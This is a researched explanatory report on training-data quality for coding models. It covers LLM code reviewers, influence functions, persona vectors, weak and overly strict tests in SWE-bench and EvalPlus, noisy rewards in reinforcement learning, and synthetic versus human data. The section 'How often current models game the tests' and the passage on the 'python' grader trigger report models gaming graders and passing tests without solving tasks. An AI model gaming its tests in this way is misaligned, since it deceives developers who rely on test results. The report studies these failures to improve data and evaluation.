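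The reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes that OpenAI's Codex agent wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. These figures don't measure accuracy, since an author can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. In a separate test on known faults, the reviewer found more of them in human-written code than in Codex's, which is encouraging for anyone checking contractors' work. But the test included only faults that an earlier model had found and people had confirmed, so it couldn't count faults that both models missed.

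Trębacz and colleagues also mention, without giving a number, that using the reviewer inside OpenAI exposed inconsistencies in evaluation datasets the company had trusted.

Other language-model critics have raised more false alarms than static analysers. In *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025), DeepSeek V3 had the highest proportion of false alarms, and SonarQube and CodeQL had the lowest, though CodeQL caught only 28% of vulnerabilities on average. DeepSeek V3 is old by late 2026, so newer models may well do better.

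A critic's results also depend on its prompt. One program that Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed was supposed to redirect visitors only to an approved site, but a specially written address could send them elsewhere. GPT-4o often presented this code as secure, and the analysers reported nothing. When the researchers mentioned the risk of open redirects, the model found the fault and fixed it. A company could give the critic a checklist of weaknesses for each type of task, although the critic would still miss any weakness not on the list.

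### Labels and code that a model finds implausible

Confident learning is a statistical method for finding wrong labels. Suppose reviewers have marked every demonstration as sound or faulty. The company trains a classifier on four fifths of these labels and has it predict the rest, then repeats this, holding out a different fifth each time, until every demonstration has a prediction from a classifier that wasn't trained on its label.

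The method then averages the predictions within each group. If the predicted probability of being faulty averages 0.7 among demonstrations marked faulty, 0.7 becomes the threshold for that group. A demonstration marked sound but given a probability of 0.85 is above the threshold, so the method counts it as probably mislabeled. Counting such cases in both directions gives an estimate of how often reviewers make each type of error, and a list of labels to check again.

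This works for ratings because they have only a few possible values. A demonstration has no such label, but a company can use a cruder method and measure how improbable the code is under a model. This would flag a misspelt function name or an answer to the wrong task. It would also flag correct code on an unusual subject, and it would miss common mistakes because the model would assign them high probability, as StarCoder2 often did with bugs from its training data.

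Confident learning has the same weakness. If most reviewers mark pasted-in queries as sound, the classifier learns to do the same. Both methods are therefore best at finding independent errors, which training tends to average out anyway.

### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Influence functions start from a fault in the trained model's output and estimate which training examples contributed to it. For a training example *z* and an output *o*, the standard formula is

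influence = − ∇L(*o*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

L is the loss, and its gradient ∇L describes how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters. H is a matrix that describes how the gradient of the training loss changes with those parameters. The result estimates how much the loss on the output would change if *z* counted slightly more in training. A negative value means *z* made the output more likely. For a model with a billion parameters, H has a billion rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it.

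If a model pastes usernames into its queries, a company could rank its demonstrations by how much they influenced that output. Secure versions of `find_user` might also rank highly because they cover the same subject. Ranking the demonstrations by their influence on the difference in probability between the insecure and secure versions would cancel out much of this effect.

Influence functions can identify a shared habit that looks normal to every reviewer, if someone has noticed the fault in the model's output. But when hundreds of demonstrations share the habit, each has only a small influence, and removing the few most influential ones changes little. The company also has to train the model before it can use this method. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, describe tracing failures back to their source data as slow and expensive, and suggest trying to predict failures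 before training.

### Predicting how a dataset will change a model

A persona vector represents a character trait as a direction in a model's internal activity. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers record the activity when the model shows the trait and when it doesn't, then subtract the second average from the first. Adding the vector while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting the vector weakens it.

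The same idea can rank training examples. *DataShield* (2026) takes the average activity over an example's answer, subtracts the activity at the end of the prompt, and measures how far the difference points towards compliance. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-ranked examples made models much easier to attack, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-ranked preserved their safety. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tests a whole dataset by averaging the activity it produces, adding this average to the untrained model's activity, and checking whether unwanted behaviour appears.

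Chen and colleagues predict the effect of training on a dataset from its text. A language model reads the dataset and rates how consistently it encourages a type of misbehaviour, and a simple statistical model combines this rating with other information, such as how common that misbehaviour is after training on other data. Given one dataset that caused the misbehaviour and one that didn't, the method rated the first as riskier about 80% of the time. The best language model that made predictions directly did so 65% of the time.

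Chen and colleagues also used these ratings to filter UltraChat, a public collection of conversations. Models trained on the filtered data chose fewer misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions than models trained on the full data. In simulated conversations, the difference was within the margin of error. In a separate test, an ordinary language-model filter had trouble spotting deliberately weak coding answers, and adding the ratings only partly solved the problem.

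These methods are suited to finding data that changes a model's character, such as a batch full of shortcuts, but they are unlikely to find ordinary bugs. Chen and colleagues designed their ratings to discount scattered noise, which is what honest mistakes mostly look like. OpenAI's test with vulnerable human-written functions supports the same conclusion. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also cautions that persona vectors summarise a model's behaviour without fully explaining it.

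### Dropping or repairing flagged examples

In the example of 10,000 demonstrations, the company could repair the 1,350 flagged ones instead of dropping them. If every repair worked, it would keep all 10,000 with the same 100 undetected faults, and the flawed share would be 1.0% instead of 1.2%. The main gain would be keeping the 950 sound demonstrations flagged by mistake and the tasks behind the 400 flawed ones.

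Repairs can also introduce faults. Xue and colleagues found that 8.7% of the rewrites they tested did so. The table uses the same failure rate, which is probably too low because real bugs are likely to be harder to fix than code smells.

| What the company does | Demonstrations left | Flawed | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 500 | 5.0% |
| Drops everything flagged | 8,650 | 100 | 1.2% |
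| Repairs everything flagged, without mistakes | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Repairs everything flagged, 8.7% of rewrites fail | 10,000 | 217 | 2.2% |
| Confirms each fault, then repairs it, 8.7% of rewrites fail | 10,000 | 135 | 1.35% |
| Confirms each fault, then drops it | 9,600 | 100 | 1.0% |

Rewriting every flagged example would therefore leave about twice as many faults as dropping those examples, because most of the flagged code was sound to begin with. Having an accurate reviewer confirm each fault before the rewrite avoids most of this damage.

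Few researchers can confirm every flag. Bandit flagged nearly 7,000 functions in Xia and Alalfi's data, too many to check by hand, so they dropped them all. Such a filter mostly removes code that handles passwords, runs commands or queries databases, which is where a model most needs good examples. In SQL, for instance, a placeholder can't stand for the name of a table, so a program that chooses between tables may have to assemble its query from text. Bandit can flag this even if the programmer has restricted the choice to a list of approved names. If the filter drops all such code, the fine-tuning data won't include the version with the approved list, and the model will have to rely on what it learned in pretraining.

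Filtering can also remove the hardest examples, because tools and reviewers find more to flag in long, complicated programs. Filtering by tests had the same effect in *OpenCodeReasoning*.

The 100 flawed demonstrations left after filtering are the ones the detector can't catch, and they may all be of one kind. Suppose 60 of them contain the same open redirect, and the company has only 90 demonstrations on redirects. Filtering preserves or increases that two-thirds majority, so the model still learns the insecure version. If the company checks the model's output with the same detector, the detector will miss the fault again. A specialist who reads a random sample of the unflagged demonstrations has a better chance of finding it, although a sample of 500 would contain only about six flawed ones.

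## Checking code by running it, and what tests miss

A static analyser can't detect that `LIKE ?` is wrong in `find_user`, but running the function can reveal it. If the database contains `annxlee` but not `ann_lee`, a search for `ann_lee` should return `None`, but the faulty version returns a record. Running code against tests catches many bugs that other checks miss, and developers rely on it to judge both demonstrations and a model's own attempts. But tests written by people can accept faulty code and reject correct code. Random errors in test results mostly slow reinforcement learning down, while errors that recur in the same way can do more harm. Ordinary weak tests did little harm to small models in the one experiment that measured their effect directly.

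### From a program to a verdict

The code runs in an isolated environment, usually a container with the right versions of the language and its libraries. The code can't damage anything outside it, and every attempt runs under the same conditions. Each test runs the code on an input and compares the result with the expected one. The code passes only if it passes every test, and a crash or timeout normally counts as a failure.

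Tasks that involve a whole software project are mostly modeled on SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from issues (reported faults and requests) that programmers had resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that each task has two sets of tests. The first set fails on the original code and passes after the programmer's fix, so it checks whether a new attempt solves the issue. The second set passes before and after the fix, so it checks whether the attempt breaks anything else. The model receives the issue and the code but not the tests.

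Developers use test results as the reward in reinforcement learning. They also use them for execution filtering, which keeps a demonstration only if its code passes. In both cases, the model learns from any false pass, meaning wrong code that passes its tests.

### Three ways to judge a set of tests

Coverage measures how much of the code the tests execute. It is easy to calculate, and high coverage is easy to reach. `find_user` has only one statement, so a test that looks up `alice` covers all of it and still misses both the `LIKE ?` bug and the pasted username.

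Mutation testing makes small changes to a correct program, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and counts how many of the altered copies the tests detect. If someone changes `=` to `LIKE` in `find_user`, the `alice` test still passes, which shows that a test is missing. The method covers only mistakes that its list of changes can produce.

Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and looks for differences in their output. Nobody has to work out the expected results by hand, so a computer can try thousands of inputs. The method needs a trustworthy second program, and it can't find a mistake that both programs contain.

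Code that behaves differently from the reference fix isn't always wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) introduced PatchDiff, a tool that generates tests to show where a model's change to a large project behaves differently from the human fix. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) applied the same idea to demonstrations that had passed their tests. In one public set, about a fifth behaved differently from the reference fix on a case the issue described. A reviewing model judged only about a third of those to be wrong. Most of the others differed in harmless ways, such as the order or format of the output.

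### Eighty times as many tests

Liu and colleagues used all three methods in EvalPlus, the project that also exposed the wrong reference solutions in HumanEval. They showed ChatGPT a solution to each problem and asked for difficult inputs, which gave them about 30 per problem. A program then altered these inputs, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce up to 1,000 more. For 83 of the 164 problems, they also wrote conditions that every input had to meet, so that no program would fail on an input the problem ruled out. They used their own corrected solutions to produce the expected results.

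When the average number of tests per problem rose from about 10 to 764, measured pass rates fell for almost all of the 26 models tested. The largest proportional drop was 19.3% when a model had one attempt at each problem, and 28.9% when it had 100 attempts and needed only one success.

Task 58 shows how a wrong program can pass the original tests. The task is to return the elements common to two lists, without duplicates and in ascending order. ChatGPT's function found the common elements and sorted them, but then converted the result to a set, a Python structure that doesn't preserve order. For `[5, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2]`, it still returned the correct answer, `[2, 3]`. The standard version of Python places small whole numbers in a small set according to their remainder after division by 8, so 2 and 3 happen to come out in ascending order. EvalPlus added a test in which both lists were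 `[6, 8, 1]`. Since 8 has a remainder of 0, it comes out first, and the function returns `[8, 1, 6]` instead of `[1, 6, 8]`.

Liu and colleagues then looked for a smaller set of tests that would work almost as well. GPT-4 passed 88.4% of the problems with the original tests and 76.2% with the full new set. Extra tests chosen to preserve the full set's coverage lowered the pass rate only to 86.0%, so they missed most of the wrong answers that the full set caught. Tests chosen to detect the same altered programs as the full set lowered it to 82.9%. Tests chosen because they had exposed other models' wrong answers came closest to the full set, at 78.7%. The three smaller sets had 11 to 14 tests per problem.

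### How many accepted programs are wrong

Suppose a set of tests passes all correct code and 10% of wrong code. If a share *s* of attempts is correct, then

share of accepted code that is wrong = 0.1(1 − *s*) / (*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*))

If 40% of 1,000 programs are correct, the tests accept all 400 correct programs and 60 of the 600 wrong ones, so 13% of the accepted programs are wrong. If only 5% are correct, the tests accept all 50 correct programs and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so 66% of the accepted programs are wrong. The last column of the table shows what happens if the tests also reject half of the correct programs.

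| Attempts that are correct | Correct programs accepted, out of 1,000 attempts | Wrong programs accepted | Wrong share of accepted code | Wrong share if tests reject half of the correct code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 20 | 2% | 5% |
| 40% | 400 | 60 | 13% | 23% |
| 5% | 50 | 95 | 66% | 79% |
| 1% | 10 | 99 | 91% | 95% |

Hard tasks therefore produce the most false passes, as long as the tests are equally lax on every task. The way a company selects its data can make this worse. Suppose half its tasks are of the 40% kind and half are of the 5% kind. If it keeps every accepted program, about 26% of them are wrong. If it instead keeps the data varied by sampling until it has one accepted program per task, 39% are wrong, because the hard tasks then supply half the examples.

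The minimum pass rate of 2% or 3% that some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted doesn't solve this problem. With these tests, a task that no attempt solved would still have a pass rate of 10%.

Real tests aren't equally lax, though. The next table uses the EvalPlus results for one answer per problem and treats the extra tests as correct.

| Model | Programs accepted by the original tests | Of these, rejected by the extra tests | Wrong share of accepted programs | Share of all wrong programs that were accepted |
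|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 56 | 8 | 14% | 7% |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 16 | 13% | 27% |
| GPT-4 | 145 | 20 | 14% | 51% |

GPT-4 wrote far fewer wrong programs than StarCoder, but the original tests missed half of GPT-4's wrong programs. A weak model's errors are often obvious, while a strong model tends to fail on details that the test writer also overlooked. In these results, the lower error rate and the higher share of missed errors cancel out, so programs that passed the tests were about equally likely to be wrong for all three models.

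*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a public collection of training tasks built like SWE-bench, and found a similarly flat pattern across tasks. A 9-billion-parameter model produced 1,854 distinct fixes that passed the tests, and at least 26% of them were wrong. The share of wrong fixes ranged from 19% to 36% and did not rise steeply on tasks that the model seldom passed. One likely reason is that lax tests also raise the model's pass rate, which makes a task look easy.

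Rajan found lower rates of wrong fixes, between about 2% and 7%, in three public sets of demonstrations that models had written and tests had filtered. Rajan counted a fix as wrong only if it failed on something the issue described and a reviewing model also judged it wrong, while Zhang and colleagues counted fixes that broke existing behaviour. Neither method finds every false pass, and no person reviewed Rajan's cases. Contractors would probably get more tasks right on the first attempt than these models did, which would lower the share of false passes. But a contractor often writes both the solution and its tests, and may overlook the same case in both.

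### Tests that reject correct code

Developers wrote SWE-bench's tests to protect their own projects, not to grade other people's solutions. In 2024, OpenAI asked 93 software developers to check 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three of them rated each task, and OpenAI used the most severe rating. The reviews flagged 61.1% of tasks because the tests might reject valid solutions, and 38.3% because the description was underspecified. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other problems, and acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict.

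One task was a report that a function in a machine-learning library ignored an option called `copy`. To pass, a solution had to issue a warning with the exact wording the project's developers chose in a later discussion, which the model couldn't see.

OpenAI screened the remaining tasks and selected 500 for a new version, SWE-bench Verified, but many faulty tests remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so any solution without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features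 that the description left out. One such task described only one of three faults that the original programmer had fixed together, but its tests covered all three.

The 59.4% rate applies only to the tasks that were hardest for a strong model, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500.

Faulty tests of this kind also give an advantage to models that remember details of the project. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled the name of an option that the task didn't mention but the project's release notes did.

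OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Human reviewers and AI agents in the audit disagreed most about tests that check too little. The humans chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

Contractors write tests specifically for grading, and their employers can tell them to allow for other correct solutions, so overly strict tests should be less common than in SWE-bench. But contractors usually have one reference solution in front of them and can easily test for its details without noticing. The usual acceptance check doesn't catch this, because it only confirms that the reference solution passes the tests and the original code fails them.

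### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than most projects apply. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 changes written by AI models and 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR expressed the models' results as a share of that figure. After this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

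Some of the rejected changes were false passes in the strict sense, because they didn't solve the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The models had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, no chance to respond to feedback. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the study doesn't show how often the strongest models of late 2026 would fail such a review.

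METR also asked maintainers about changes that the tests had rejected. A maintainer considered a rejected change valid for only one of 27 issues. OpenAI found far more tests that were too strict because it looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing.

### Reinforcement learning when errors are random

Tests make two kinds of error, and their combined effect on learning depends on a single number in the simplest theory:

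J = share of correct code that passes − share of wrong code that passes

The tests in the worked example have a J of 0.9. If errors are random, the average training signal shrinks in proportion to J but still points in the right direction as long as J is above zero. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 programming problems with artificially unreliable verdicts. The model learned when J was positive and got worse when J was negative, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies. But the theory is incomplete, because the type of error also mattered. At a J of 0.3, the model's final score was 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 when verdicts were accurate.

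Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP. They randomly selected groups of attempts at the same task and reversed all the test results in each selected group. With 20% of the groups reversed, the final score stayed within about one percentage point of normal training, and with 30% it was about two points lower. Reversing a group's results exactly reverses its effect on the model, so when 20% of groups are reversed, the other 80% outweigh them and leave a net push of 60% of the usual strength.

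Errors that affected single attempts did more damage. At a rate of 10%, they lowered the best score by about four points, though most of these comparisons used only two training runs. All three researchers work for Handshake, which sells training environments and so has an interest in the finding that imperfect ones are good enough. They acknowledge that their experiment doesn't cover persistent blind spots, because they drew new random errors each time the model was given a task.

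### Reinforcement learning when errors repeat

A weak test's errors are consistent rather than random, because it accepts the same wrong program every time. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* using arithmetic problems, where the right answer is never in doubt. They altered the grader to accept any answer that contained a particular word.

When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with it. It still did most of the arithmetic, but it stopped improving early because nearly every answer earned the reward. When the word was "python", the model began writing Python-like code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. Gupta and Joshi report final success rates of 64% with "Certainly" and under 1% with "python", compared with 86% with an accurate grader. Consistent false rejections only delayed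 learning, since the model could learn to avoid whatever triggered them.

The error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. A model could collapse even if very few of its early answers contained the trigger. The outcome depended more on whether the model used the trigger often enough to discover it, and on how much extra reward it earned from using it.

Ordinary weak tests look less dangerous so far. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 MBPP problems, using either the original tests (about three per problem) or the roughly 100 per problem that EvalPlus generated. For the main 1.5-billion-parameter model, the original tests gave 8.4 percentage points more reward. But on new problems the two trained versions' scores differed by only 0.2 points, and the analysis found that a true gap of more than 0.75 points was unlikely.

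Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that about half were definitely wrong. Most of the rest failed because the extra tests were faulty. But false passes did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that the weak tests failed to correct existing errors but didn't teach new ones. The models were small, the programs were short and training lasted only 400 steps, so the models had little opportunity to learn a useful shortcut.

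The errors were also predictable before training. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and measured the share that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This share correlated at 0.80 with how often training later rewarded such false passes on the same problem. A company could use the same check to decide which contractors' tests to improve first.

### Removing the faulty tasks

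Zhang, Xu and colleagues' work on SWE-Gym comes closest to measuring the benefit of better tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged whether each test required something that could not be learned from the issue or the project's code. To confirm a suspicion, a model had to write a reasonable alternative fix and show that the tests rejected it. The models did this for 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect requirements without knowing the models' verdicts, and both agreed on 33.

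The researchers then trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. The audited tasks raised its score by 2.4 points more than the original tasks did on SWE-bench Verified, and by 2.7 points more on SWE-bench Pro.

Dropping the tasks that the model never solved is a common filter that uses far fewer resources, but it brought no such benefit. Of the original training tasks that the model never solved, 74% had a test that rejected correct fixes, so the filter removed many faulty tasks. But a model learns nothing from a task it always fails, so removing those tasks changed little. The harmful tasks were the faulty ones that the model sometimes passed. They supplied about a fifth of the groups that affected training, and the filter kept them all. In one such task, the issue asked for a warning without specifying its text, and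 only attempts that reproduced the original developers' sentence passed the tests.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also added tests to catch false passes. The new tests caught about a quarter of them, but the model's final scores did not change detectably. This doesn't prove that the false passes were harmless, because the benchmarks' own tests have similar gaps and would accept many of the same wrong fixes.

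### How often current models game the tests

A model can also pass by deliberately exploiting the grader, which in some experiments led to worse behaviour outside coding. Rajan told Claude models to write changes that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the issue. An attempt counted as a success if the change passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix. The older model succeeded on about a fifth of the tasks and the newer one on more than half. Some of these changes may have been valid solutions that differed from the reference fix, and the models saw part of that fix, which a model in training would not.

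Models exploit tests much less often when nobody asks them to. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison of 13 frontier models on tasks graded by scripts, in which the rate of gaming ranged from zero to just over 20%. Rajan sampled passing solutions from five leading models on another benchmark and confirmed about 1% as wrong, which is a minimum, and not all of those errors were deliberate. Another audit of that benchmark, with different models and rules of evidence, rejected more than 40% of passing attempts. Estimates this far apart mainly show that researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a wrong pass.

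### Writing better tests

*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method for strengthening SWE-bench's tests. The method first finds the code that a fix affects and generates tests that execute it. It then generates wrong fixes that pass all the tests so far and writes new tests to reject them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that the strengthened tests rejected about a fifth of the fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified.

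Adding tests can also cause more correct programs to be rejected. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes generated tests that caught wrong programs but also failed verified correct ones, because the inputs were too slow to process or broke the rules of the problem. Its remedy is to run every new test on known correct programs and discard the tests that too many of them fail.

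Rajan's results show why this step is necessary. The reference fix failed 62% of the repair tests that a language model wrote and Rajan could check. Another model, asked whether a test would block a particular wrong fix, was right in only about half of the cases that Rajan could settle by running the code. A later version of the process kept a test only if the reference fix passed it and the wrong fix failed it. This version produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one set of demonstrations.

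### What tests rarely cover

Tests can miss security flaws because most of them check that code does what its users want, not what an attacker might do with it. One demonstration that Rajan found to be wrong removed a login service's requirement for an encrypted connection. Another sent a cookie to every subdomain of a website, although the option it implemented was meant to prevent that. Both had passed their tests. For `find_user`, a single test that searches for `' OR '1'='1` and expects `None` would reveal that the username is pasted into the query, but only a writer who has thought of SQL injection will include it.

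Tests reveal almost nothing about maintainability, because they run the code without checking how it is written. Code with three copies of the same query passes as easily as code with one. As a second check, static analysers and human reviewers are most useful for catching problems like this.

Unstated intent is harder to deal with. The request for `find_user` doesn't specify what should happen when the database is down, so a version that reports the user as missing will pass unless a test simulates that failure. A test that does simulate it may reject reasonable code that handles the failure differently. Zhang, Xu and colleagues handled such cases by adding the missing requirement to the task description and leaving the test unchanged. On the repaired tasks, the untrained model passed about two more of its eight attempts on average. On one task, adding a single sentence raised its successes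 from zero to seven.

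## Human-written versus model-written training data

A computer can run and test code no matter who wrote it, so a company can have a model write the demonstrations, and even the tasks and tests, instead of paying programmers. This synthetic data costs less, and a model can produce almost any amount of it. In the few comparisons that used equal amounts of each, synthetic data trained coding models about as well as human-written data or better. But when one model (the teacher) writes all the examples, it can repeat the same mistake in millions of them, and its own tests may miss it. Most synthetic data still depends on human-written code at some stage.

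### How Meta made synthetic code for Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes in detail an early synthetic data pipeline, which produced more than 2.7 million coding examples for supervised fine-tuning. Meta still collected human annotations for code, but its researchers saw synthetic data as a cheaper addition that didn't depend on the annotators' expertise.

About a million of the examples began with random snippets of existing code. The researchers gave the model a snippet and prompted it to write a programming problem inspired by it. This method, OSS-Instruct, came from an earlier project, Magicoder, and is meant to make the problems more varied. The model then solved each problem and explained its reasoning in comments. Static tools checked the solution, and the model wrote tests and ran them. If anything failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. About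 20% of solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction, and the researchers kept only examples that passed every check.

After a failed test, however, the model could change either the code or the test, so a pass shows only that the two agree. If the model misread 100 requests and repeated the misreading in its tests for 80 of them, those 80 wrong solutions would pass. If a separate test writer shared only 10 of the misreadings, 10 wrong solutions would pass. Meta's researchers acknowledged that their checks didn't guarantee correctness.

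Smaller Llama models improved significantly when trained on a larger model's output. But training the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own output didn't help and sometimes made it worse. This may be because, according to the theory of imitation, a model that imitates its own samples should keep making mistakes about as often as before. Tests add information from outside the model by removing some of the faulty samples, which is why Meta introduced them. *Code Llama* (2023) had already reported higher HumanEval and MBPP scores after training models on their own output, filtered by tests.

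Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 judge the correctness and style of the code in other examples. Keeping only examples with perfect marks lowered benchmark scores at first, mainly because the filter removed too many difficult requests. Meta then revised the answers to some of the hardest requests until those answers passed.

### Recipes from 2025 and 2026

The amount of synthetic code has since grown enormously. *CodeAlchemy* (Gupta, Prasad and Panda, 2026) describes turning public code in 15 languages into more than 500 billion tokens of improved code, exercises and conversations, which is more than any company could pay people to write.

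Developers also synthesise whole tasks for coding agents. According to *Tev* (2026), the first large collections gathered real issues and their tests from public projects. For later collections, developers insert bugs into working software or have a model write a problem description from a change that a programmer made. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes having a model write the descriptions, with an instruction to leave out details that would reveal the solution.

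These pipelines check the tasks themselves. In *IQuest-Q1* (2026), the reference solution has to pass the tests and an attempt that changes nothing has to fail. Another agent looks for contradictions between the instructions, the solution and the tests. The first check is weak by itself, since the faulty SWE-Gym tests that Zhang, Xu and colleagues found had all passed a similar one. In *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), several agents attempt each new task independently, which exposes descriptions that don't match their tests. The agents use different harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools), but agents running on the same model could still misread a task in the same way.

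In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on about 1,500 synthetic tasks. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 37.2% to 61.5%. For each task, a separate model took a real project and wrote a problem description, a reference fix and tests. The model in training then attempted the task, and the pipeline could revise the description if the task was too easy or too hard.

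One task was to find the narrowest interval containing a given share of the data. The first description didn't specify whether points at the ends of the interval counted, and every attempt failed. When a second description specified this and defined the interval's width, half of the attempts passed. A third description named the faulty method and the input that made it fail, and all attempts passed. The code and tests were the same each time, so a synthetic task can look difficult only because its author left something out of the description.

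Kim and colleagues also found that between 28% and 38% of the stated requirements in each of the five batches of tasks matched at least one test. Older tests in the same projects may have covered some of the rest, but the model could probably ignore many requirements and still earn the full reward.

### Comparisons of equal size

Xia, Shen and colleagues (2025) directly compared human and synthetic demonstrations in *LeetCodeDataset*. Using about 2,600 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website, they fine-tuned one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on people's solutions from GitHub and another on solutions written by a larger Qwen model. They had checked that the solutions in both sets were correct.

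*SWE-Synth* (2025) compares real and synthetic bugs as training data. A model made the synthetic bugs by rewriting functions and classes in working projects, and the researchers kept the versions that failed tests. Models wrote the fixes in both training sets, so the comparison is only about who wrote the bugs.

| Training data | Test | Score with human-written data | Score with model-written data |
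|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,600 solutions, Xia and colleagues | HumanEval | 55.5% | 79.9% |
| | MBPP | 53.4% | 77.5% |
| | LiveCodeBench | 14.0% | 15.4% |
| | Newer LeetCode problems | 10.9% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 successful repairs, *SWE-Synth* | SWE-bench Lite | 11.3% | 11.7% |
| | BugsInPy | 19.6% | 17.7% |

Models trained on the synthetic solutions scored 24 points higher on the two easy benchmarks. Both sets of solutions had passed checks, so errors can't explain much of this gap, and style is a likelier cause. The human solutions had few comments and little explanation, and Chandra and colleagues had found that just paraphrasing human solutions raised scores. OpenAI's contractors had to explain their approach in writing, so their demonstrations might have been better training data than these human solutions. On the newer LeetCode problems, the gap was four problems out of 256.

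The synthetic set also depended on human-written solutions. Xia and colleagues used them to calculate the expected result of each test. When the larger model kept failing a problem, they showed it code from the human solution as a hint.

The bug comparison is less informative than the similar scores suggest. On SWE-bench Lite, the model had solved 11.0% of the tasks before any training, so neither set helped much. On BugsInPy, training on real bugs raised the number of bugs it fixed from 37 to 62 out of 317, and training on synthetic bugs raised it to 56. The synthetic bugs were at least realistic, since eleven people with Python experience correctly identified bugs as real or synthetic only 55% of the time.

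The main advantage of synthetic bugs was their number. Training on all 9,459 raised the SWE-bench Lite score to 15.3%, compared with at most 13% from training on the 2,438 real tasks in SWE-Gym. The researchers had generated about 21,800 altered programs in 120 hours on one 48-core machine and discarded more than half. By contrast, Barber and Denain reported that a single task from a commercial supplier typically costs hundreds of dollars or more.

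Realism can still matter. In *SWE-smith* (2025), model-written issue descriptions trained an agent about as well as the original ones, but the most effective bugs recreated real ones by undoing programmers' fixes. *SWE-Lego* (2026) found that real tasks were more complex and synthetic tasks more plentiful, and that training on a mixture worked better than training on real tasks alone.

### One teacher or many writers

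These scores count solved problems, so they don't show which mistakes each model learned. Which mistakes a model learns depends less on how often the writers of its training data make mistakes than on whether they make the same ones.

Suppose any writer, human or model, has a 10% chance of habitually pasting usernames into database queries. If 200 contractors write equal shares of the database demonstrations, usually between 6% and 14% of the demonstrations will be insecure, and a model trained on them can avoid the habit when sampled at a low temperature. If one teacher writes them all, there is a 90% chance that none are insecure and a 10% chance that all are. The average error rate is the same, but the single teacher's data may contain no correct examples to outweigh the mistake.

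Splitting the data equally among three teachers would cut the chance that most examples are insecure from 10% to about 3%, if the teachers' habits were independent. Their habits probably aren't independent, since Ron and colleagues' coding agents shared mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students had. A group of 200 contractors probably still varies more than 200 samples from one model, but none of the equal-size comparisons measured this.

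Models tend to mark their own answers leniently, so a teacher model may miss errors when it checks the data it wrote. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a tool for making synthetic data that lets developers choose a separate model as judge for this reason.

Once found, a teacher model's mistakes are easier to correct than those of human contractors. The company can add a sentence to the model's instructions and generate the data again, whereas it would have to retrain contractors and pay them to redo the work.

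This matters most for security, because recent models write much safer code when asked to. A teacher model that isn't asked for secure code could fill a dataset with code that works but is insecure. *Secure-Instruct* (2025) describes a pipeline for producing secure examples cheaply and without human effort. Its developers used CodeQL to judge the trained models' programs, and manually checked 291 that CodeQL had marked as secure.

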